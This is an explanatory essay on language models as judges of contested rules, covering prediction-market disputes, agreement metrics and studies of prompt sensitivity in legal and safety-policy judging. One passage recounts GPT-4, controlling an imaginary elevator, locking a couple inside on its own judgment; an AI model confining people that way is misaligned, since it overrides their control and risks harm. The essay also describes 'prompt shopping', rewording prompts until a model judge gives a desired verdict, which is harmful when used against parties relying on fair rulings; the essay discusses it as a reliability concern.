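# Language models as judges of contested rules: how far they agree and what their disagreement means

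## What a model judge does and how agreement is measured

A model judge is a language model that decides cases under a written rule. It receives the rule, the facts of a case and an instruction to decide, and it returns a verdict, such as "violation" or "no violation". Companies and researchers use or propose model judges to settle prediction markets, to check posts and AI answers against a policy, and to decide what a contract covers, mainly because models are faster and cheaper than people. Most cases are easy, but some are contested, meaning that competent readers of the rule give different verdicts.

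In May 2025, for example, the online betting platform Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothing since the Russian invasion of 2022. According to *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, from the crypto news site The Defiant, the market would pay "Yes" if an authentic photograph or video, taken and made public between May 22 and June 30, showed him in a suit. The answer would rest on a "consensus of credible reporting", and the reported conditions do not define a suit.

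On June 24 Zelensky came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black blazer, matching trousers and a collared shirt, without a tie. Users proposed "Yes" on June 25 and again on June 30, and other users disputed both proposals. The market closed as "No" on July 8, after holders of a crypto token called UMA put 93 percent of their voting power behind that answer, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, part of a community-written history. Trading had reached $242 million by then, but that figure counts a share each time it changes hands, so less money was staked on the answer at the end. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* noted that more than 57 percent of the volume came in the last six days, when the market should already have paid out.

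Some losing traders alleged that large token holders had rigged the vote, but The Defiant found no proof, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it. The complaint relevant here was about the rule. *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*, in DL News, quoted Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, who argued that the criteria "ask if the media believes it is a suit". Most outlets that covered the summit had called the outfit a suit. The other side pointed to the blazer's stylised cut, the missing tie, and UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit.

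Polymarket Guide's *The NATO Dispute* went through the coverage outlet by outlet and found the word "suit" mostly in headlines. The BBC's headline had "black suit", while the article below it described a black jacket, trousers and shirt. By the guide's count, the only credible sources that described him as wearing a suit were Politico and a PBS photo caption. That count is debatable because it treats a BBC headline as weaker evidence than a BBC paragraph, and nothing in the reported rule ranks them that way. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

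### Four sources of disagreement

Two readers can disagree about a case like this because one of them lacks a fact, one has misread the evidence, a word in the rule is vague, or the rule does not cover the case.

Missing facts also held up a Polymarket question in March 2026, on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei was "out" as Iran's supreme leader by February 28. Bloomberg Law reported in *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) that payouts were delayed while traders argued over the timeline of the attack. An agreed time of death would presumably have ended most of that argument. A public fact can also be missing from the material the judge sees. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three language models resolve 1,189 finished questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for such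 bets. One question paid "Yes" if the actor Glen Powell hosted an episode of Saturday Night Live's 51st season. Powell did host one, but the ten articles that the search returned listed hosts of that season without naming him. All three models answered "No", which was reasonable given those articles.

A judge can also misread the evidence or the rule even when it has both. In the suit market, The Defiant listed Reuters among the outlets that called the outfit a suit, but Polymarket Guide found that Reuters had mentioned only a jacket. Either one of them misread Reuters or they looked at different articles, and anyone with the articles could find out which.

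Checking the facts can't settle what counts as "suit" or "permanent" in borderline cases. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes how the word "permanent" held up a $345 million Polymarket question on an Iran peace deal after an interim agreement. Institutions can even handle a vague word differently when they have the same footage. When the rapper Cardi B danced onstage at the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket ruled that this was a "performance", while Kalshi declined to decide and in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

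A gap is a situation the rule does not cover. The suit rule relied on credible reporting, but the published conditions do not list the credible outlets, specify how many make a consensus, or settle whether a headline counts or whether the May decision is binding. Polymarket's rule for a $59 million market on whether it would launch its US platform before the end of 2025 also had a gap. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers that November, and traders disagreed over whether this counted as going "live" (Bloomberg Law, *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself*, 2025). The dispute could also be classed as one over a vague word, but it seems more likely that whoever wrote the rule had not thought of a launch in stages.

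Separating these is useful because they have different remedies. More searching fixes missing facts, and a more careful judge fixes misreading, but neither helps with a vague word or a gap in the rule. A case with either problem may be indeterminate, meaning that the rule and the known facts leave more than one verdict defensible. The suit market looks indeterminate, since people who agreed on every garment in the photographs still disagreed about the answer. But someone who thinks the May decision is binding would call "Yes" a plain error, so whether a case is indeterminate can itself be contested.

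### Where model judges work

In market resolution, the judge decides whether an event met the conditions of a bet. Kalshi leaves this to its own staff, and Polymarket accepts a proposed answer unless someone disputes it. Disputes affect a small share of markets but are no longer rare. *Strange Judges*, from the newsletter ReadOn, reported more than 1,150 in the first months of 2026, citing the trading terminal Betmoar. That is more than in all of 2025. Language models are already part of the process. UMA (2025) described the Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI agent that gathers evidence and reaches its own answer on live markets, in parallel with the people who propose answers but without staking money. Researchers like this setting because nearly every market ends with an official outcome, which they can use as a reference ruling, the decision against which they score a model's verdict. For the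 suit market the reference ruling is "No", so a model that answered "Yes" would count as wrong.

A second use of model judges is finding policy violations. A social network has rules about what users may post, an AI developer has rules about what its model may answer, and the judge decides whether a given post or answer breaks one. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies the AI version. This version grew out of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method in which a model compares answers against written principles and the results are used to train the final model. An inconsistent judge therefore affects the final model's training as well as mislabeling individual cases. He and colleagues find ambiguity both in the drafting of rules, where a principle such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment" leaves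 a great deal open, and in the application of even a well-drafted rule to new facts.

In their illustration, OpenAI's GPT-4 controls an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a passenger said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model locked a couple in the elevator to protect them. It later let them out, stating that keeping them any longer risked more harm than good. Asimov's laws have no clause on how to weigh confinement against infection, so the model supplied its own rule and later replaced it with a different one.

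Contract terms raise the same problem. Suppose a home insurance policy covers a "sudden" escape of water, and a pipe behind a wall drips for nine days before it bursts. A judge must decide whether the policy covers the damage from the drip. Unlike bets and content policies, contracts have a body of law for interpreting them. Many courts read an ambiguous term in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, so a case that the wording leaves open can still have a legally correct answer. A model judge given only the policy text might not apply this principle. Reference rulings are also scarcer for insurance claims, since few reach a court.

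### One ruling, step by step

Kota's thesis includes the full prompt and several individual rulings, so a reader can follow one from beginning to end. That ruling concerns a market that paid "Yes" if "Star" appeared on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl* before January 1, 2026.

The model first receives the rule text. A reader who saw only the question might take Star for a guest artist, but the resolution criteria gave instructions for matching words in lyrics, so the market was about whether the word "star" occurred in a song. Titles mislead in this way often enough that Nechepurenko (2026) insists that a title is not the governing rule, which includes the named sources, the end date, the edge cases and any later clarification. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* reconstructs how 185,550 Polymarket questions moved towards settlement. Nechepurenko counted only 1,549 clarifications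 from market creators, fewer than one for every hundred questions. He also matched clarifications to the formal requests for an answer that they affected. In 83 percent of the 1,711 matches, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer. A model judge that works from the original wording may therefore apply a rule that the market's creator has since amended.

Kota's system then gathered evidence by sending each question to a search engine, keeping up to ten sources, and dropping anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Every model got the same packet of sources. For the album question, the packet held articles with titles like "Lyrics Revealed", though the models may not have processed the full text of all of them. How the system cuts its extracts can decide a case. In the suit market, a packet of headlines would have favoured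 "Yes", while a packet of paragraphs from the same articles would have favoured "No".

The instruction told the model to act as an expert resolution agent, read the criteria carefully, analyse all the sources and give priority to reports of things that had already happened. If the evidence was ambiguous, the instruction was to "use your best judgment". This last line matters because the output format allowed only YES or NO. Polymarket's own process also allows an even split of the payout and a "too early" answer that sends the question through the process again. A model under Kota's instruction would have had to answer YES or NO on Zelensky's blazer, in the same form as it would for a football score.

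On the album question, all three models returned the verdict "No". The official answer was "Yes".

The three models gave the same verdict, but their written reasons show two different mistakes that the verdicts alone would not have revealed. One model wrote that no person or entity named Star appeared on the album as a performer or contributor, so it had applied a different rule. The other two correctly treated the question as being about a word, but wrote that the lyric sources did not mention it. A model can give a justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer, but here the reasons at least show a reader where to look for the mistakes.

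Last, the model outputs a stated confidence, which expresses in words or numbers how certain the verdict is. The model that had invented a performer called Star gave 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether such numbers are informative is a separate question.

### Four kinds of consistency

In reports on model judges, "consistent" and "reliable" can refer to at least four different measurements, and the reports often don't specify which.

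Self-consistency is how often a model repeats its verdict when asked the identical question again. Models choose each word partly at random, so the answer can change between runs. Prompt sensitivity is how often the verdict changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not, for example when "Did he wear a suit?" becomes "Was he wearing a suit?" Agreement between models is how closely different models' verdicts match on the same cases. Agreement with people is how closely a model's verdicts match either a reference ruling or the verdicts of a human panel, a group of people who judge the same cases under the same rule.

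A good score on one of these measures implies little about the others. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket questions three times each and took the majority answer as the model's verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 64 percent of the questions, and its verdicts matched the official outcome on 78 percent. GPT-4o-search-preview, a related model built for web search, gave the same answer in all three runs on 86 percent of the questions, but its verdicts matched the official outcome on only 71 percent.

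This can happen because repeating a question exposes only random error. Taking the majority of three runs removes some of that error, which probably helped the less steady model, but it does not correct a systematic one. A judge that always counts headlines as credible reporting will answer "Yes" every time, and will be wrong every time if the official reading relies on the body of the article. Self-consistency is also easy to produce, because most systems have a setting that makes the model choose its most probable next word at each step. With that setting, almost any model will repeat itself almost perfectly on identical input, but it may still change its verdict when a clause moves to another place in the prompt.

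Agreement between models has a similar weakness because different models tend to be wrong on the same cases, which researchers call correlated errors. One of Kota's questions paid "Yes" if the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts at about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate version, enough to pass the threshold. All three models added up these figures but answered "No" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law, so their three votes carried about as much information as one. Kota calls this a shared bias towards caution, but one could equally attribute it to a missing fact, since the packet didn't confirm the enactment.

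A model's measured agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with. If a human panel splits 60 to 40 on a case, the model will disagree with at least 40 percent of the panel whatever it answers. If the reference ruling settled an indeterminate case, a model can give a different answer without making a mistake about the rule or the facts. For example, scoring models on the suit market alone would show which of them share the UMA voters' idea of a suit.

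### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It flatters judges whenever one verdict is much more common than the other, as in content moderation, where most posts break no rule. Take 100 invented posts and two judges, A and B:

| | B finds no violation | B finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A finds no violation | 88 | 5 |
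| A finds a violation | 5 | 2 |

The judges agreed on 90 of 100 posts, so raw agreement is 90 percent. But at least one judge found a violation in 12 posts, and they agreed on only 2 of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave verdicts at its usual rate without looking at the posts. Each finds no violation in 93 of the 100 posts and a violation in 7. They would agree on "no violation" with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 and on "violation" with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, for a total of 0.8698. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so these judges achieved less than a quarter of the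 possible agreement beyond chance.

A judge that answers "no violation" to every post would agree with B on 93 posts, more than A did. But the expected agreement is also 0.93, so kappa drops to 0. That seems right, because this judge's answers don't depend on what the posts say.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on how often the judges agree. Had the two judges agreed on 45 violations and 45 non-violations and disagreed on the other 10, with each calling 5 of those violations, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.23. Judges of similar quality may therefore get a low kappa on a moderation task and a high one on a balanced set of test cases. When violations are rare, kappa can also depend on very few cases. If A and B had agreed on 4 violations instead of 2, with each still finding 7 in total, kappa would have been 0.54. It seems wise to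 check the underlying counts before drawing conclusions from a difference between two kappas.

Two measures related to kappa appear often in this literature. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among a fixed number of judges greater than two. It averages the share of judge pairs that agree on each case, and calculates chance agreement from how often each verdict occurs across all judges and cases. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so it can handle missing verdicts and graded scales on which small disagreements count less than large ones.

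All of these measures describe a whole set of cases. To find the cases that divide a panel, He and colleagues use the entropy of the verdicts, which measures how spread out they are. Entropy is the sum of −p × log p over all the verdicts that occur, where p is the share of judges giving each verdict. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. If five judges split 3 to 2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is −0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits. A 4-to-1 split gives about 0.72 bits, and a unanimous panel gives 0. With two possible verdicts, the maximum is 1 bit, at an even split.

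A single entropy score is coarse, because five judges with two options can produce only three values. Five judges choosing by coin flip would split 3 to 2 more than 60 percent of the time. The averages over thousands of cases that He and colleagues report are much steadier.

He and colleagues use the entropy of the verdicts to approximate how ambiguous the rules are in a given situation. This assumes that the judges are reasonable interpreters, meaning that they stay with the text, have some legal or practical ground for their reading, and reason without contradiction. Five different language models stand in for such interpreters. If one of them misreads the conversation, the entropy rises just as it would for a vague word. Entropy also fails to reveal an error that all the models share. Kota's three models all gave the same wrong answer to the Medicaid question, where the official answer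 was "Yes", and the entropy of their verdicts was 0.

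## Experiments that reword the question

Much of the evidence on prompt sensitivity comes from American law. When parties dispute a word in a contract or a statute, judges often give it its ordinary meaning, the way an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful way to find that meaning would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. According to *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), judges mostly rely on intuition and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or searches of large text collections.

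### The case for asking a model what words mean

In their 2024 article "Generative Interpretation", the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed language models as another such tool. The proposal could work even if the models were sometimes wrong, as long as they were harder to misuse than the tools judges already had.

Judge Kevin Newsom, of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, tried the idea that year in two concurrences, separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, and the family sued him over their daughter's injuries. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", so the court had to consider whether that word included installing a trampoline. Newsom asked chatbots for its ordinary meaning. In *United States v. Deleon*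 he did the same for "physically restrained", a phrase from the federal sentencing guidelines, because the case raised the question of whether it describes someone who stays put because another person is pointing a gun.

Newsom argued that because developers train these models on everything from novels and doctoral dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, a model should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word better than any one judge can. Later, in *Deleon*, he made the more modest claim that models are an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

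Purushothama and colleagues doubt that the training data works this way. They argue that when a model gives a plausible account of a word, it is probably imitating what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and language forums, rather than generalizing from how people use them. If so, Newsom consulted something closer to a blend of dictionaries than to Roberts's poll. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein objected in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that a model's answers may not be stable and, separately, that even stable answers may not measure ordinary meaning. Rewording a question tests only whether the answers are stable.

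Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, searched for small edits to Newsom's two queries that would produce the opposite answer, and found some for both. Because the search was deliberate, it shows that such wordings exist but not how often someone with no stake in the answer would happen to use one.

### Five contract questions in 2,000 versions

Jonathan Choi, also a law professor, tested many wordings without choosing them for their effect. His article, "Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges", reused the five contract scenarios from "Generative Interpretation", which had used 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 write 2,000 versions of each scenario. He then recorded the token probability of each of the two possible answers, which is the probability a model assigns to that answer as the next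 word. He concluded that the models' judgments depend heavily on the phrasing, the choice of model and the method of turning its output into an answer.

Choi's figures measure how widely the probabilities spread, but a wide spread need not change the verdict. A model whose probability for "covered" ranges from 70 to 95 percent answers "covered" every time. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) therefore used Choi's reported numbers to estimate how often the verdict would flip. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, they estimated that it would flip in at most 1.8 percent of the 2,000 versions in one scenario, at most 3 percent in another, and between 2 and 9 percent in a third. The estimates for the remaining two scenarios were 28 to 52 percent and 31 to 47 percent.

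Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own proposal, and they had to infer the rates from summary statistics. But even by their estimate, GPT-4.1's answers split almost evenly on two of the five questions. All five scenarios come from appellate litigation, where both sides had found enough to argue about. Lawyers can evidently disagree about a question that a model answers the same way in 98 of 100 wordings.

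The flip rate also depends on how the verdict is measured. For one of Choi's scenarios, Arbel and Hoffman calculate that token probabilities imply a flip in at least 28 percent of versions, while Choi's other measure, based on the model's confidence, implies at most 3.5 percent. They cite earlier research in which the most probable first word disagreed more than 60 percent of the time with the answer the model then wrote. But Purushothama and colleagues checked this by hand for their own experiment and concluded that first-word probabilities were the better measure. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks and found that rigid scoring methods can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. Some of the spread in Choi's results may therefore come from the measurement, though it is hard to tell how much.

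Arbel and Hoffman's other reply is that people vary too. In a separate part of the study, Choi asked people and models questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that the typical person's answer was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, and the worst of three models was 24.1. Their point is fair, since the alternative to a model is not a perfect judge. But their calculation measures how far people disagree with one another, and a person who disagrees with most others may still give the same answer when the question is reworded.

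*LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber, 2025) accepts Choi's result and recommends a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories instead of writing text. The article reports that a classifier called Arbitrus was perfectly consistent across all the rewordings in a smaller version of Choi's test. Its authors built Arbitrus, so this is a company's test of its own product. A program that answers "covered" to every question would also be perfectly consistent. The article calls consistency that people can amend a judge's highest purpose, but someone with a claim at stake would presumably also want the answer to be right.

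Grimmelmann and his co-authors argued that no experiment can show a model's legal interpretation to be correct, because there is no accessible ground truth to compare it with. Arbel and Hoffman responded by creating one from real contracts. They hid a term that the parties had negotiated, described an event that would trigger it, and asked lay readers, practicing lawyers and models to predict what the term provided. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and models 88 percent, and the models gave the same answers under different prompts.

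Arbel and Hoffman also changed other terms of a contract in ways that altered its meaning, and the models' predictions moved in the direction that the new terms implied. This test can detect a model that ignores the contract, which would pass every rewording test because its predictions would not change.

The models were right 88 percent of the time overall, but their accuracy depended on the hidden term. They were nearly perfect when it was commercially normal and right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman attribute about two thirds of the success to general expectations about how deals are structured. A model could therefore give steady answers because it knows the usual arrangement, even when the contract departs from it. Every hidden term had also once been written down, so we can't learn much from the test about events that the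 parties never considered.

### Nine question forms for 138 insurance claims

Choi used only five scenarios, and some of the machine-written paraphrases changed the wording quite heavily. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, taken from a 2023 study led by Brandon Waldon. Each names a type of coverage, defines it and describes a loss. In one, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's GPS unit. The model has to decide whether the driver is covered, given how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

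The researchers kept the scenario the same and asked the question in nine forms. The plain form asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed this to "no or yes". A third asked whether the person was *not* covered. Four more asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with the statement that the person was covered, or with the statement that the person was not. The last two offered the verdicts as options A and B, one in each order. For the yes-or-no forms, the researchers added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the model's first word, did the same for "no", and took the answer with the larger total as the verdict.

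The experiment covered 15 models, for 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The verdict was the same across all nine forms in 9 of those combinations.

The models were not answering at random, although coin flips would produce about the same result, since nine flips come up all heads or all tails once in 256 tries. On the plain form, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three gave it to all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. Such a habit shows up as inconsistency because if a model answered "yes" or "A" to every question, its answers would mean "covered" on five of the nine forms and "not covered" on the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned model (one trained further to answer questions and follow instructions) split exactly five to four on 129 scenarios, which fits that pattern.

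Some of the forms are also hard to parse. Someone who thinks the claim is covered has to answer "yes" when asked whether they disagree that it is not covered, and plenty of people would get that wrong. The two "disagree" questions, the "agree" question with a negation, and the first of the option lists produced minority verdicts most often, and together accounted for 67 percent of them. Without these four forms, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33 percent of cases. Random guessing would give unanimous verdicts on the remaining five forms about 6 percent of the time, so the models did better than chance, but in two thirds of cases the verdict still depended on which of five fairly ordinary questions they got.

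GPT-4, the only commercial model of the 15, gave the same verdict on all nine forms of the question in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but it gave the same verdict on at least seven forms in 125. One or two forms are enough to break unanimity, so the count of unanimous scenarios understates how consistent a model like this is. Those forms still matter if someone chooses them on purpose. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party with money at stake tries different wordings until the model gives the answer the party wants.

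### How the verdicts compared with people's answers

The 2023 study had also put the scenarios to more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each scenario, who could answer yes, no or "can't decide". Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered" and tested how well the difference predicted the share of people who had answered "covered". They measured the fit with R-squared, the proportion of the variation between scenarios that a straight-line prediction accounts for.

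GPT-4's answers to the plain question fit people's answers best, with an R-squared of 0.60. Only one other model, the instruction-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, exceeded 0.5, and its fit varied greatly between question forms. On one form the correlation was negative, so the model leaned more strongly towards "covered" when fewer people did.

GPT-4's probabilities correctly predicted the majority's answer 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time, because the majority took that view in 84 of the 138 scenarios. The 83 percent is somewhat inflated, since the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between the two verdicts. They consider it too low for a court, as it means a wrong answer in about one case in six.

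Divided opinion among laypeople explains only part of their mismatch with GPT-4 in a separate study by Eric Martínez, which used disputes that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of the questions, and on 83 percent when Martínez kept only those with a clear majority. It therefore still went against a clear majority about one time in six. Martínez sees this as good news, because courts tracked the laypeople's consensus no better.

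One of GPT-4's misses concerns Belinda, a sculptor who fills her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 0.85 higher than the other answer, but only 17 percent of people agreed.

The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 missed a plain condition of the policy, since paint isn't water. Another is that the model answered a narrower question than the people in the 2023 study did. Purushothama and colleagues added an instruction to the original materials, telling the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub surely is one. The people may have been weighing the whole definition. Either way, the policy is not very ambiguous about paint,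 and the disagreement seems to come from a misreading or a badly aimed question, which wouldn't justify calling the case indeterminate.

All of these results come from models that are old or lightly trained. GPT-4 dates from 2023, one of the others was GPT-2, and the rest were open models with little training beyond next-word prediction and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose these models deliberately, because Newsom's argument rested on the quantity of training text and they wanted to test whether that quantity is enough by itself. Their results are good evidence against that argument but weak evidence about the models a company would use as a judge today.

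In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider gave similar scenarios to OpenAI's GPT-5, with and without "reasoning" (the step-by-step working that newer models produce before they answer), and collected new human judgments. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still didn't match people's well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) summarises the research on current models similarly: they are less sensitive to framing than small models and correlate to some degree with human judgments, but still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. So the instability that worried Choi has shrunk faster than the disagreement with people. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5, and the gap with people may have narrowed.

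### Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning

In a contract case, the question varies while the contract stays fixed. But a company that uses a model judge to enforce its own policy could have worded that policy in many equivalent ways. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether the choice of wording affects the verdict. Their judges read a safety policy and a log of an AI agent's actions, then returned "safe" or "unsafe".

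Three kinds of rewrite kept the meaning. One rearranged the sentences, one replaced words with equivalents (such as "must not" with "is prohibited from"), and one moved the exceptions from the middle of the policy into a section at the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including the strength of the prohibition, the exceptions and the default decision. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged.

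Weng and colleagues also asked each judge the identical question three times and subtracted the rate at which its verdict changed between those runs from the rate at which it changed after rewording. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge, because it changed its verdict after 7 to 9 percent of the rewrites of each kind. But it also changed its verdict in 6.8 percent of comparisons between identical runs, so rewording added only about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero.

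| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Added by equivalent rewrites | Added by moving exceptions | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind companies use for large volumes of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol is much larger. The last column comes from a test that changed the policy's meaning from strict to lenient. Nearly every flip in that test went from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should.

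Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones and cannot tell them apart. The table does not support that very well for large changes in meaning. For most of the small judges, switching to the lenient policy flipped between five and twenty-odd times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, and for GPT-5.4-mini it flipped many more still. The table supports the claim better for small changes in meaning. Softening "must not" to "should avoid" added between −2.5 and 6.1 percent for the four small judges, about the same as the equivalent rewrites.

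The ranking of the judges also changed with the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the small judges under the first policy but the most affected under a second, differently structured one. A company would therefore need to run the test on its own policy, since a model's good result on one policy may not carry over to another.

### Flips on clear and ambiguous cases

This study is especially useful because it tries to separate flips in ambiguous cases, which might be excusable, from flips in clear cases, which aren't. Its main source of cases is ASSEBench, a public collection in which each log has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a case ambiguous if the two labels differed and clear if they matched. Only about a tenth of the collection is ambiguous by this definition, so they sampled 150 cases of each type.

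Even on the clear cases alone, equivalent rewrites added flips: 2.7 percent for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 percent for Claude Haiku, 3.7 percent for DeepSeek and 21.5 percent for Gemini. The Gemini figure is inflated because it counts every unreadable reply as a flip, although an unreadable reply isn't a change of verdict. The judges had to reply in a fixed format that a program could read, and Gemini often got the format wrong. Without those replies, its figure is 6.5 percent.

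Weng and colleagues then classified flips as "explainable" if they happened on an ambiguous case or after a rewrite that shifted the meaning slightly, and "unreasonable" if they happened on a clear case after an equivalent rewrite. A few were borderline. Between 53 and 72 percent of the small judges' flips were explainable, and between 18 and 43 percent were unreasonable. They treat the unreasonable shares as upper limits, because rewrites that moved the exceptions to the front might change which duty stands out. Without those rewrites, between 15 and 34 percent of flips were unreasonable.

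The label "explainable" is generous because it depends on where a flip happened, not on what caused it, so a random flip on an ambiguous case counts as explained. Half of the sampled ASSEBench cases were clear, and three of the five main types of rewrite were equivalent, so random flips would have put roughly 30 percent in the unreasonable group. The actual share was 31 percent for Claude Haiku, 29 percent for Gemini and 43 percent for DeepSeek. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at 18 percent, was well below the random rate. For most of these judges, then, a flip was little help in finding the ambiguous cases.

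By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.6 Sol's unreasonable flips are probably ordinary variation between runs, since equivalent rewrites gave it no more flips than identical reruns did. This casts doubt on one reason Weng and colleagues give for rating the model "fragile", which is that 31 percent of its flips were unreasonable.

In one of Weng and colleagues' examples of an unreasonable flip, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called this "unsafe" under the original policy and did so again on all three reruns. When they moved the exceptions to the front of the policy, the verdict became "safe", although no exception applied to the case. They rightly present this as a failure of measurement. But if the refusal was correct, the judge's repeated verdict was wrong, and an irrelevant edit corrected it.

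### Asking the identical question again

Weng and colleagues used the most-probable-word setting, which should make a model give the same answer on every run. Commercial systems do not fully achieve this, and the rerun rates in the table show that two of the five judges gave different verdicts in more than 6 percent of comparisons. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a study by Berk Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between identical runs under such settings.

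Longer legal tasks have the same problem. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial reasoning models summaries of whole cases and asked which party should win. Purushothama and colleagues describe the result as significant instability, with answers that changed even when the model and the prompt stayed the same. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found low consistency when models score the quality of generated text, with ratings "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Scores on a scale can vary in more ways than yes-or-no answers, so a model judge with two possible verdicts would probably be more consistent than that.

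Verdicts can also change over months. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on construction insurance policies in which an exclusion has exceptions that have exceptions of their own. An early version reported that GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, got 7 of 11 scenarios right. A later run on the same scenarios got all 11 right, and the paper withdrew the first figure because none of its saved programs could reproduce it. In another scenario, GPT-5.4 had given the wrong verdict, but by April 2026 the same prompt produced the right one. The provider may have updated the model, the first answer may have been a chance error, or the test program may have had a fault, and an insurer that had denied a claim based on the earlier verdict would have trouble finding out which.

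Repeating each question takes little effort and matters for interpreting any rewording study. If a researcher asks each version once and takes the written answer, every random change looks like an effect of the wording. Choi avoided most of this problem by reading the model's answer probabilities directly, as did Purushothama and colleagues. Weng and colleagues avoided most of it by subtracting the rate at which answers changed when the same question was rerun.

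### What a flip reveals about the rule

If a verdict changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, something other than the rule and the facts affected it. That is a fault in the judge, whether or not the rule settles the case. A flip therefore doesn't by itself show that the rule is indeterminate, although a judge that rates two verdicts almost equally should be easy to tip from one to the other.

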